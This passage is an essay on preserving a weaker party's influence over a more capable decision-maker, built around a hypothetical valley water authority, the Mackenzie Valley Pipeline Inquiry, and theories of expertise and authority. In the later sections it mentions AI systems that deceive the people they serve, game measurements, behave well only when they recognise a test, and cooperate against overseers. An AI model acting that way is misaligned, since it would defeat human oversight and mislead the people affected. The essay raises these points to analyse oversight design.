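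The benchmark also assumes that the same behaviour helps everyone. Some people would rather delegate a choice than answer five questions about it, and someone with no other adviser may be worse off when an assistant declines to recommend anything. A more important problem for measuring influence is that the score covers only the assistant's replies, not what happens to the user afterwards. The agent in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial argued honestly and left every decision to the analysts, yet a coin flip settled most of them. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power has a similar gap because it calculates what people could achieve according to a model.

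Researchers could test the benchmark by randomly assigning people high-scoring or low-scoring assistants. If the benchmark works, changing which option the assistant leans toward should affect people's choices less in the group with high-scoring assistants.

### Losing influence over many decisions

The farmers can lose influence so slowly that each year's test detects no loss. Suppose they want 40 per cent and the authority's system recommends 80. Each season, talking with the system moves their preference a tenth of the remaining distance toward 80, and the authority then diverts exactly what they ask for. They ask for 44 in the first season, 56 in the fifth and 66 in the tenth. An auditor who varied their stated preference in any of those seasons would measure their influence as 1.

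The farmers may have changed their preference because they learned the wells were safer than they had feared. To find out, the auditor could give some randomly chosen farmers a different adviser for several years, or give them the same facts without a recommendation. If these farmers' preference stays near 40, the system's advocacy probably explains the change in the others.

People may also become less able to judge proposals themselves. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trild of 52 software developers in which those with AI help scored lower on a comprehension test. Those who used the AI for explanations instead of handing the work over to it didn't score lower, but they chose to use it that way and may have been keener to learn. The farmers could check whether their own judgement is declining by assessing a few proposals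 without help each year and comparing their scores.

Moon and Boudreaux's study for RAND describes three mechanisms. Two of them, having fewer human decision-makers and adding AI systems to the deciding group, are easier to track than the third because an auditor can count the coalitions large enough to pass a measure. Suppose a committee has nine members and needs five votes to pass a measure. If all nine are human, 256 different groups of members are large enough. If an AI system takes one of the seats, 93 all-human groups can still pass a measure without its vote. The number falls to 29 with two AI members, 7 with three and 1 with four. With four AI members, humans still hold a majority of the seats, but they must all agree to pass anything the AI members oppose.

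The count is a warning sign and doesn't measure influence directly. Four AI members who always voted as the farmers wished would take no influence from them. The count also stays at 256 if an AI system only writes the list of options (the third mechanism), and an override rate doesn't measure this either.

The auditor can test for this kind of agenda control by planting a good option. An independent engineer could prepare data for 20 imaginary valleys, each with a workable plan that suits its farmers at a reasonable price for the authority. The auditor would give the data to the planning system and count how often the planted plan, or one as good, appeared on its list. If the plan was missing from 15 of the 20 lists, the system might be biased or might be poor at finding plans. Repeating the test with plans that favour the authority would help show which.

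### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a whole society could lose influence in this way, without any AI system seizing power or any single step looking like a mistake. Economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Losing influence in one area can also make people more likely to lose it in another, as when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to change the law.

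In the valley, this could happen without any change to the farmers' legal rights. Suppose the authority can divert 80 per cent of the water without the farmers' consent, but needs them to operate the sluices. If a strike would hurt the authority as much as diverting 25 percentage points less, the farmers might be able to negotiate the diversion down to 55 per cent. Once the authority installs automatic gates, it can ignore a strike and divert 80 per cent.

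A common objection is that people would still own property and vote, and could have capable AI systems working for them. If those systems were loyal, they could warn people that they were losing power and help them organise against it. This would help a good deal, but it depends on people's systems matching the ones that companies and governments use. People would also have to act on the warnings while competition pushed every company and country to automate. A state that kept humans in slower roles might fall behind its rivals.

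Governments with large oil revenues need less of their citizens' work and taxes. Many of these governments are unaccountable, which gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but Norway's is an exception. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the outcome depends partly on what protections people have before their work stops being needed.

Researchers can't randomly assign whole societies to automation, so measuring influence on this scale means comparing what people wanted with what governments did. Gilens and Page (2014) did this for 1,779 policy questions in the United States. They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect after controlling for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. Critics pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine questions in ten.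 Average citizens therefore often got what they wanted, and there were few disagreements that could show whose preferences counted. A government could repeat the comparison every few years as AI systems take on more work, concentrating on questions where citizens disagree with the owners of those systems.

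## A complete decision procedure

An auditor might not discover that the farmers have lost their influence until the authority has dug its canal. The farmers need a procedure that protects their influence before anyone decides, and Canada came fairly close to having one in the 1970s.

### The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry

A group of companies called Arctic Gas wanted to pipe natural gas from Alaska and the Canadian Arctic to markets further south. The $7 billion pipeline would run through the Mackenzie Valley, home to Dene, Inuit and Métis people, many of whom lived by hunting, trapping and fishing. In March 1974 the Canadian government appointed Thomas Berger, a judge from British Columbia, to study the project's effects and report on the conditions the government should attach to it.

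Berger first held hearings on how to run the inquiry, so the people affected had a say in its rules. *Preliminary Materials* (Knowles and Waddell, 1975) summarises his decisions. The main participants, including the companies, had to list every relevant study they held, and the inquiry's lawyers got a similar list from the government. Any participant could ask for any listed study unless Berger ruled it privileged. The people who wrote the studies had to face cross-examination, and each side had to summarise its evidence early enough for the others to prepare.

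The formal hearings, held mostly in Yellowknife, took evidence from 300 experts. Berger's report to the government, *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland* (1977), describes how he also went to all 35 communities in the region and heard almost a thousand residents, who could speak in their own languages. The national broadcaster aired summaries of the expert evidence in English and six indigenous languages so that people in the villages could respond to it. Berger also had reason to hear residents directly because the Territorial Council claimed to speak for all northerners and supported the pipeline, while indigenous organisations opposed it unless the government first settled their land claims.

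The government had asked what conditions to impose on a pipeline, which left little room for the answer that nobody should build one yet. Berger let indigenous groups argue for that answer anyway. He also considered the gas pipeline together with the oil pipeline that the government expected to follow it.

In April 1977 he recommended that no pipeline cross the northern Yukon, where it would threaten the calving grounds of a large caribou herd. For the Mackenzie Valley, he recommended a ten-year delay to settle the land claims and set up the institutions the settlement would require. Much of his argument concerned what could be undone. The gas would still be there in ten years, but he thought that once construction started, the government could not keep its promises about land. He compared this to the Canadian prairies a century earlier, where the railway and the settlers had made similar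 promises impossible to keep.

The government was free to ignore all of this. According to NiCHE's *MVPI@50* (2025), the report virtually ended the proposal, and the National Energy Board, which regulated pipelines, rejected it too. In September 1977 the government agreed with the United States on a route along the Alaska Highway instead, though nobody built its northern section. By the time companies proposed another Mackenzie Valley pipeline in the 2000s, several of the valley's peoples had signed land-claim agreements, and an indigenous-owned group could own up to a third of the project. The companies abandoned it in 2017.

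### How far the inquiry protected the weaker party

Of the four abilities, understanding benefited most from the inquiry, because residents heard what the experts on each side claimed, in a language they spoke, before giving their own views.

It also let them test the companies' claims to some extent. The companies planned to chill the gas so that the buried pipe wouldn't thaw the permafrost. But in unfrozen ground, a chilled pipe freezes the soil around it, and the soil can heave and damage the pipe. Berger noted that the companies kept making fundamental changes to their solution to this problem. That was a good reason to doubt the design, but the inquiry had no scored predictions for judging how far to trust the companies' other forecasts.

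Indigenous groups proposed their own plan for self-government and an economy based on renewable resources. Berger called the plan a first draft, but said it was as rational as any programme devised for the North. He wanted the ten-year delay to give the groups time to pursue it.

The residents had no power to refuse. Berger could only inquire and report, and he acknowledged that the government could build a pipeline across their land if it judged this to be in the national interest. The outcome was close to what nearly every indigenous community had asked for, but it's hard to say how much their opposition affected it, because gas discoveries in the region had been disappointing and the government had another route available. The residents also depended on a judge they hadn't chosen. Someone who read the same instructions more narrowly might have only listed conditions for a pipeline.

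### Paying people to take part

The government funded the research and participation of indigenous and environmental groups through the inquiry. It also funded the region's chamber of commerce and association of municipalities, which made it harder to dismiss the money as a subsidy for opponents.

*Travels with Tom* (Loo, 2025) notes that people still celebrate the inquiry as a model of participation. Later reviews built on its practices but had narrower mandates, according to IsumaTV's *The Immediate and Lasting Impact of the Inquiry*. Participants could also get much less funding than they needed. Park's *Interveners unhappy with Mackenzie funding* reports that, for hearings on the later Mackenzie pipeline, government agencies gave 19 groups C$380,000, about a tenth of what 36 groups had asked for. Three environmental organisations that together asked for almost C$80,000 got C$15,000. If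 an expert charges C$100 an hour and reads 20 technical pages an hour, C$15,000 pays for reading 3,000 pages and leaves nothing for checking a calculation or writing a reply.

The regulator gave participants $5 million for a later review of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline. Most of the 51 First Nations and Métis groups that received money got $80,000 each, according to *Anti-Trans Mountain pipeline funds flow from unexpected sources*. Equal payments are easy to administer, but the cost of checking a plan depends on how long and complicated it is. The farmers could ask for a fund equal to a fixed share of what the authority spends on preparing its plan, so they would have more money if the authority made the plan longer.

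### A procedure for the valley

The inquiry had no protected fallback, no scored predictions and no binding vote. A procedure for the valley could keep the parts of the inquiry that worked and add these three.

| Step | Owner | Time limit | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the fallback of 20 per cent | A court | From before the authority spends anything until the vote takes effect | The old gates stop working, or the diversion exceeds 20 outside the agreed trial |
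| Fund an adviser | The farmers, with the authority's money | 6 weeks | The authority delays her pay or blocks the farmers' choice |
| State the consequences and check that the farmers understand them | A neutral hydrologist | 8 weeks | Farmers who pass the check can't say what would change their vote |
| Score predictions from a trial diversion of 25 per cent | An outside record-keeper | One season of 6 months | The score misses the agreed standard |
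| Run counter-proposals on the authority's model | The farmers' adviser | 3 months from full access | The authority calls plans unworkable without giving a reason |
| Hold a binding vote | An election officer from outside the valley | 1 month | Building starts before the count |
| Review the result, with power to reverse it | A panel that the farmers can call together | Every year | The diversion stays too high after the panel orders a cut |

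The steps up to the vote take about thirteen months. The farmers then choose among the authority's plan, their own plan and staying at 20. The authority doesn't have to build the winning plan, but if it declines, the river stays at 20. The authority would accept the farmers' plan of 40, which it prefers to the present 20.

The fallback has to come first because the authority could otherwise let the old gates rust while everyone else prepares for the vote. The adviser has to arrive before the hydrologist finishes the statement, so that the adviser can add consequences the hydrologist missed. The trial comes before the counter-proposals because the authority's plan and the farmers' plan will run on the same model. If that model is wrong about the wells, it will be wrong about both plans, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake. The yearly review should keep scoring predictions after the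 vote because groundwater responds slowly.

When a step fails, the parties repeat it and the river stays at 20. Each side then gets 20 points per season of delay instead of 40, so neither gains by stalling unless it expects the other to give up.

An outsider who helped prepare the authority's plan should not be responsible for any step. According to ABlawg (2016), a law blog at the University of Calgary, the northern pipeline reviews produced milestone rulings on several matters, including the impartiality of decision-makers. In 1976 the Supreme Court of Canada barred the National Energy Board's chairman from hearing the Arctic Gas application because he had helped plan the project in an earlier job.

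### Removing one part at a time

Suppose the farmers can refuse a plan, but nobody independent tells them what it would do. The authority presents a plan that takes 55 per cent of the river at the main gate, but doesn't mention the boreholes that would take another 25. The farmers would accept anything up to 60, so they accept a plan they think takes 55 when it really takes 80. They lose 40 points, twice what they would have lost by refusing.

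That lie would fail if the farmers' own plan for 40 were on the ballot, because they would prefer 40 to 55. The authority would have to pass off its 80 as something at least as good as 40. A right to make counter-proposals therefore gives the farmers some protection against deception, although a large enough lie would still work.

The table shows what a ruthless authority could achieve if the procedure lacked only one part. The row on predictions instead involves an honest mistake.

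| Missing part | What could happen | Level | Farmers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The farmers vote for their own plan | 40 | 0 |
| Protected fallback | The authority declines the farmers' plan and builds its own | 80 | 40 |
| Funded adviser | The farmers' plan has a technical fault, leaving only the authority's offer | 60 | 20 |
| Statement of consequences | The authority passes off 80 as something close to 40 | 80 | 40 |
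| Scored predictions | A faulty forecast hides the fact that 30 would be best | 40 | 10 |
| Counter-proposals | The authority makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 60 | 20 |
| Binding vote | The authority thanks the farmers and ignores them | 80 | 40 |
| Review | The authority takes 2 points more each season | 60 after ten seasons | 20 |

The Mackenzie inquiry had neither a protected fallback nor a binding vote, yet no pipeline followed. The authority in the table wants only water, whereas the Canadian government also had to answer to voters who could read Berger's report. This accountability to voters benefited residents of the Mackenzie Valley, but they couldn't rely on it.

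If the farmers can't get every part, they should probably insist on the fallback and the vote, because they can't supply these themselves. They might find a university hydrologist who will advise them for free or help them write a rough statement of consequences. But they shouldn't readily give up an independent statement either, because they might never notice boreholes missing from a plan, whereas they would see the authority drop the vote and could protest.

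### When the full procedure is worth its cost

The Mackenzie inquiry cost C$5.3 million, according to UBC's *The Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry*. That is less than 0.1% of the price of the Arctic Gas pipeline, but it excludes what the companies spent on taking part and lost by waiting.

Suppose the farmers in the valley lose 30 points by using the full procedure. They lose 20 because the river stays at 20 for a season when it could have been at 40, and another 10 because of the time spent in meetings. Suppose a quick decision would also get them 40, unless it went wrong and left the river at 80, which would lose them 40 points a season. The last column of the table shows how likely that mistake must be for the procedure to be worthwhile, assuming the procedure always prevents it.

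| Decision | Cost of the procedure | Loss if a quick decision goes wrong | Chance of a mistake that justifies the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible after one season | 30 | 40 | Above 75% |
| Permanent | 30 | 400 | Above 7.5% |
| Permanent, with a tenth of the water at stake | 12 | 40 | Above 30% |

The permanent loss is 400 points because the farmers value each season at 0.9 times the one before. In the last row, the loss from delay falls to 2 points, but the meetings take just as long. Permanence matters most here, so a small permanent change can deserve more care than a large one the farmers can undo next year.

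The European Commission's scientific advisers and ethics advisers recommended a similar approach to AI in a joint statement of 16 November 2026. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they accept that lower-risk uses may move faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of their developers. The valley procedure needs outside owners for the same reason.

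Stronger oversight can still leave out the people a decision affects. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) responds to the joint statement with an invented example of a housing clerk who oversees an AI tool that ranks applicants. The clerk may change any placement, but has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each. The applicants have no part in the process. In the valley, a time limit should therefore depend on how long the farmers need to do the work, and a shorter procedure should keep their vote even if it drops the trial season.

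An adviser, a short statement and a vote might be enough for a one-season rise to 30 per cent. To change the gate schedule by a few hours, the authority could give notice and let any farmer object.

The authority might then divide a large plan into small ones. If it could raise the diversion by 5 points at a time without the full procedure, it could get from 20 to 80 in twelve steps. The rule should measure every increase from the last level the farmers approved under the full procedure. It should also count any construction that makes later increases likely, much as Berger considered the oil pipeline along with the gas pipeline.

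### Emergencies

If the towns have ten days of drinking water left, they can't wait thirteen months for a vote. The authority may need to install temporary pumps within days, but a short-lived shortage doesn't justify a permanent canal.

Some deadlines are only commercial. Arctic Gas was competing with El Paso, an American company that wanted to ship Alaskan gas by tanker, but Berger ruled that he wouldn't shorten the inquiry to improve Arctic Gas's position. To keep commercial deadlines out of the emergency rule, the farmers and the authority can agree on a physical trigger, such as the towns' reservoir falling below a marked level. Someone outside the authority should check the level.

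Emergency powers tend to last when the person who holds them can also renew them. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder. A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and each extension can last at most three months. The first extension needs a simple majority, and each later one needs 60 per cent of the members.

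The valley could use a similar scale. The authority could act alone for 14 days and would need a judge's approval for another 30. The next extension would need the approval of a majority of the farmers, and each one after that would need 60 per cent. The river would return to its previous level if an extension failed. A yearly limit on emergency days would stop the authority from declaring a new emergency each time the old one ended.

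The ban on connecting new towns during a trial should also cover emergency water, and the authority should compensate the farmers for any emergency water it takes. Suppose the agreed level is 40 and the authority takes 80 for 30 days of a 180-day season. It gains about 7 points and the farmers lose about 7. If it had to give them 10 points in compensation, it would have no reason to invent an emergency. In a real shortage, the water would be worth far more than 10 points to the towns, so the authority would still take it.

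## Whether the weaker party should decide, and how far that holds as the gap grows

The valley's procedure lets the authority act alone for 14 days in an emergency. If the authority's planning system produces better decisions than the farmers do when the towns are short of water, it probably does so for the rest of the year too. That raises the question of why the farmers should have a vote at all.

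### The case for rule by the competent

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people should judge democracy by its results, which he thinks are poor. In his view, nobody has a fundamental right to a share of political power, but citizens have a right to competent government. He favours epistocracy, in which a person's voting power depends on what they know.

Brennan gave the main argument earlier, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). He argues that a jury that ignores the trial and convicts anyway wrongs the defendant, even if the defendant is guilty, because it carelessly puts him at serious risk. Brennan concludes that only competent people, deciding competently, may force high-stakes decisions on others. He thinks this applies to voters, because their votes help to govern other people too.

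The farmers' mistakes would harm other people too. Suppose they misread a forecast and keep the river at 20 per cent when 40 would suit them better. They and the authority each lose 20 points, and the authority supplies towns whose residents have no vote in the valley. *The Bossy Majority* (Caplan, 2006) makes a similar point about trade. Caplan thinks that if a panel of economists stops a majority from imposing a tariff, it is mainly preventing the majority from bossing consumers around.

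Brennan blames voters' ignorance on weak incentives, not stupidity. In an article for the Los Angeles Times (2016), he says that people might learn basic economics for $10 million, but not for a 1 in 100 million chance of winning it, which is worth ten cents. This explanation fits the valley poorly. If 51 farmers are each equally likely to vote either way, one farmer's vote decides the result about 11 per cent of the time, and her own well may depend on it, so she has good reason to study the plan. But if the planning system is far enough ahead of her, she could study all winter and still be unable to judge the plan, and the worry about competence would remain.

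### Estimating what informed people would want

Taking votes away from people who fail a test can leave some groups with very little say. Brennan's "simulated oracle" is meant to avoid this. Everyone votes, takes a short knowledge test and gives some personal details. A statistician then estimates what the same population would support if it knew more, and the government acts on that estimate.

Suppose 100 farmers vote on a plan that would dry out the lower wells. Half of them depend on those wells, but few of that half pass the test.

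| | Farmers with lower wells | Other farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed, among those who pass the test | 9 of 10 | 6 of 30 |
| Opposed, among those who fail it | 12 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

If all 100 farmers vote with equal weight, 33 oppose the plan and it goes ahead. If only the 40 who pass can vote, 15 oppose it and it still goes ahead. Under the oracle's assumptions, 90 per cent of all the farmers with lower wells and 20 per cent of the others would oppose the plan if they had better information. That makes 55 votes against, so the plan fails.

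The oracle tries to estimate the farmers' informed preferences, but the farmers can't easily tell whether its estimate is right. It bases its estimate for 50 farms on ten people. If the statistician forgot to ask which wells people use, the oracle would treat all the farmers as one group, put the opposition at 37.5 per cent, and approve the plan.

Brennan acknowledges that people might rig the test. He suggests, among other things, letting voters choose it, since they may know what a competent voter should know even if they can't answer hard questions about trade policy.

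### What the farmers know and what the authority wants

The farmers know better than any hydrologist what they want, such as whether they would prefer a large harvest or a secure one. This supports letting them choose between outcomes, but not forecast them. The argument weakens if a system can predict people's choices, as the AI proxies usually did for resuscitation decisions. But people work out some of their preferences by having to choose, and a farmer may not know whether she would sell the lower field until someone makes her an offer.

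The stronger party's aims may also differ from the farmers', and this argument gets stronger as the gap grows. Suppose two planning systems both want 80 per cent, but the weaker one can mislead the farmers into accepting only 50, while the stronger one can get them to accept 80. The farmers lose 10 percentage points with the weaker system and 40 with the stronger one. Proof that a system shared the farmers' aims would answer the argument, but that proof also gets harder to check as the gap grows.

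### Why expertise doesn't confer authority

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He asks such experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the doctor's right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

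Estlund thinks a justification for political power has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. The view that one's own race should rule the others, for example, doesn't count as reasonable. Even if the pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Similarly, the farmers might reasonably doubt that the authority's system makes the best decisions, even if it does.

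Estlund also thinks the quality of decisions matters. If democracy were valuable only because it is fair, flipping a coin would do just as well and take less effort. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get the right answer. Democracy has to do better than chance, though it doesn't have to be the most accurate method.

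This last condition is harder to meet when the gap is wide. If the farmers understood so little that their votes were no better than coin flips, people would have less of a duty to obey their decision. The authority still wouldn't gain a right to decide, because the farmers could reasonably doubt its fitness to do so.

Brennan replies that he claimed only that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. His claim might justify limiting the farmers' power over the towns' water, but it doesn't by itself give the authority any power over the farmers. A review published by the Cato Institute describes another of his proposals, a council of knowledgeable people who could veto democratic decisions. In the valley, such a council could block a disastrous plan the farmers had voted for, but it couldn't impose a plan of its own.

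In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund concedes that majorities boss people just as panels of experts do, and that some bosses can be legitimate. So the farmers need a justification for any power they have over the towns, just as the authority needs one for its power over them.

### Power that the weaker party can't control

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, so on his view even a slave whose kind master never interferes is unfree. Farmers would also be unfree if a benevolent system gave them exactly 40 per cent but they couldn't contest its decisions.

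In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) asks what happens to such arguments when an AI system with a role in government is far more capable than the people it governs. He argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. People can normally reduce domination by reforming an institution, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost thinks these reforms no longer address the cause if the domination comes from the capability gap itself.

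This may be too pessimistic, because capability and power are different things. A system that forecasts very well but can't move the gates has no direct power over the river, although it might still persuade whoever does. Rost assumes that his system already holds authority, so his argument is a strong reason to be careful about granting it, but it doesn't show that every highly capable system dominates people.

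Robert Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) argues against guardianship, or rule by a class of people with superior knowledge. Guardians would need both exceptional knowledge and exceptional virtue, and Dahl thought no identifiable group had shown itself fit to rule. Rost points out that a superintelligent system might have the required knowledge. It would still need the virtue, and people would struggle to test the character of a system that could work out what they were testing for.

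### The right to take risks

Brennan's surgeon and jury put others at risk, but people also make risky decisions about their own lives. In the late 1960s, Bengt Nirje formed a group in Sweden in which people with and without intellectual disabilities planned outings together. Nirje said that "to be allowed to be human means to be allowed to fail," and the members with disabilities were to make their own decisions, even if they made mistakes.

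In 1972 Robert Perske argued that too much protection takes away people's dignity and stops them from developing. He named this idea the dignity of risk, and he meant prudent risks, not certain disasters. A farmer who plants a crop that needs a lot of water, against expert advice, mostly risks her own harvest, so the argument applies to her choice unless she would also drain her neighbour's well.

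Perske thought something is a risk only if nobody knows beforehand whether the person will succeed. Better forecasts could therefore shrink the range of choices his idea protects. Suppose a farmer thinks a new well has an even chance of reaching water, while the planning system gives a 99 per cent chance that it will be dry. If the system could forbid whatever it predicted would fail, she would lose freedom every time its forecasts improved. She keeps that freedom if the system may only warn her and she may still dig at her own expense. This rule protects more than Perske's prudent risks, but it may be the only version of his idea that still works when the gap in ability is very large.

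### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most promising account of how a more capable party could gain real authority. On his service conception, someone has authority over you if following their directives would help you act on the reasons you already have better than relying on your own judgment would. Raz adds that getting the decision right must matter more than making it yourself, which probably rules out orders about whom to marry.

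Suppose the farmers waste 12 per cent of their water when they time the sluices themselves, and 4 per cent when they follow the planning system's instructions. They already want to avoid waste, so they have good reason to follow the instructions. A good record of predictions checked against outcomes can therefore support giving the system some authority, but only over the matters that record covers. Accurate forecasts of well levels don't show that the system is right about how much the farmers should give up for the towns.

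Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's directives also help only if they are easier to follow than the reasons behind them. He adds that even if citizens have reason to obey experts, different citizens may have reason to obey different ones. The upper farms might do best by following the authority's system and the lower farms by following a university hydrologist, in which case neither expert has authority over the whole valley.

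Rost sees this as the best route to legitimate AI authority, because people would only have to judge a system's results, not its reasoning. But they would have to compare those results with what would have happened otherwise, which is hard once the system has changed everything around them. A capable system could also influence the measurements. If the farmers judged it by ten wells, it could send extra water to those ten. They could guard against this by choosing the wells at random after the water had been allocated, but that wouldn't help with effects they can't measure.

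### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might be unable to judge a system's decisions. The reasoning may be opaque, meaning they can't see it, or incomprehensible, meaning they couldn't follow it even if they saw all of it. Disclosure can fix many kinds of opacity but not incomprehensibility.

His example of opacity is COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores, subject to warnings, even though the company that makes the tool kept its method secret. In one study, the tool's predictions were hardly better than those of untrained volunteers. Anybody with training in statistics could assess the method if the company published it. A determined reader can also follow a difficult 200-page court judgment, but a superintelligent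 system might reason in ways that no reader could follow.

The distinction may be less sharp than this suggests. People can sometimes check an argument piece by piece even when they couldn't follow it as a whole, and AI debate tries to help them do this. Rost accepts that if the problem turns out to be opacity after all, better tools might solve it.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies six tests to existing arrangements for overseeing AI, along with nuclear inspection, which people often propose as a model. The tests ask whether an arrangement:

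- justifies its decisions in terms that people could accept;
- can hold those responsible to account;
- can correct or stop the system;
- lets affected people contest decisions;
- leaves decisions at the lowest level that works; and
- keeps working under stress.

| Arrangement | Main obstacle to oversight | Would disclosure help? | Tests strained or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Trade secrets | Yes | 3 |
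| US regulation of medical AI | More than 1,250 devices to review | Partly | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Standards bodies turn ideas such as fairness into technical rules | Partly | 3 |
| Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | Inspectors can count centrifuges but not AI capabilities | No | 2 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models can detect tests and change their behaviour | No | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Companies write, run and interpret their own tests | No | 6 |

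The table is ordered roughly from the smallest capability gap to the largest, except for nuclear inspection, which is only an analogy. The medical regulator does best because it can recall products and withdraw approval. The voluntary commitments fail or do poorly on every test, but that may be because they are voluntary, not because the systems are so capable. Without them, there is little evidence of a trend.

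Both of Rost's papers are conceptual. He devised the tests, chose the cases and rated them himself, and he offers the patterns as hypotheses for others to check. The experiments with debate and other oversight games are better evidence of how quickly oversight gets harder as the capability gap widens.

### When checks fail together

When one check on a decision-maker fails, people can usually rely on others. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation is on target, and appoint someone else next time. Rost argues that a radical gap in capability makes these checks fail together, because following a system's reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions all require an independent assessment that people can no longer make.

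Suppose each of three checks misses 20 per cent of bad plans. If the misses are independent, a bad plan gets past all three 0.8 per cent of the time. If half of each check's misses come from a shared cause that defeats all three, the figure rises to about 10 per cent. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would barely reduce it, but adding one that also missed 20 per cent and didn't share the weakness would cut it to about 2 per cent.

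Rost infers joint failure from what the checks have in common, without measuring it. Still, by the arithmetic, even a partly shared weakness would matter a good deal. In the valley, three committees that all rely on the authority's explanations may protect the farmers less than one committee plus a gate that physically can't open past 50 per cent.

### What still works across a wide gap

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. Rost notes that a nuclear inspector doesn't have to be as capable as the people who built the plant. The farmers can read a mark on a well without understanding the forecast. But this works only when they can inspect evidence for a claim. Tests can show that an AI system has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one, so the farmers couldn't confirm by testing that the planning system was unable to deceive them.

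The farmers might also use several systems to check one another. Rost argues that laypeople can normally choose between experts because each expert belongs to a community of rivals, and that the most capable AI systems have no such community. The second claim seems too strong while several companies are building systems of similar ability. But these systems may share training data and therefore mistakes, and they might cooperate against the farmers. Rost himself suggests that any acceptable AI authority would need several systems that check one another, though his analysis assumes only one.

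A veto with a safe fallback requires less understanding than supervision. The farmers only have to decide whether they trust a plan enough to give up the present 20 per cent, which they know from experience, whereas to supervise the system they would have to judge each decision it makes. Rost likewise notes that a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how a system works.

The farmers may give up more by refusing as the system improves, though. Suppose they can't judge a plan at all. If an honest plan would gain them 20 points over the present level and a dishonest one would lose them 20, they should accept only if they think the plan is more likely than not to be honest. If a better system's honest plan would gain them 100 points and a dishonest one would still lose them 20, they do better on average by accepting if the chance that it's honest is above one in six. They could still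 veto any plan, but they would have good reason to approve some that were probably dishonest.

### Which ability weakens first

Of the four abilities, understanding probably weakens first. A far more capable system can foresee many consequences that would never occur to the farmers. They might still understand every consequence it lists but have no way of knowing whether it left out one that would change their choice.

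The farmers' ability to propose plans is likely to weaken next. They can always say what they want, but they will increasingly need a capable system to turn it into a workable plan and to tell them whether a better one exists. They should be able to keep testing for longer where they can soon see the results for themselves, such as water levels, unless the system learns to behave well only when it recognises a test.

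Refusing effectively requires the least understanding, so people could still do it when the gap is widest. Rost's ratings give this some support. The tests that require people to follow what a system is doing are under strain in more of his cases than the test of whether anyone can stop it. But the UK institute fails that last test outright, because no law lets it block a dangerous model. People can't refuse effectively if nobody has given them the power to, whatever the size of the gap.

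The farmers might also give that power away. Rost describes how legislatures that see a system do well could hand it one area after another, each time for sensible reasons. The farmers might let the system time the sluices, then choose the crops, then set the diversion. To limit this, they could make each transfer expire after a year unless they renew it, and stay practiced enough at timing the sluices to take the job back.
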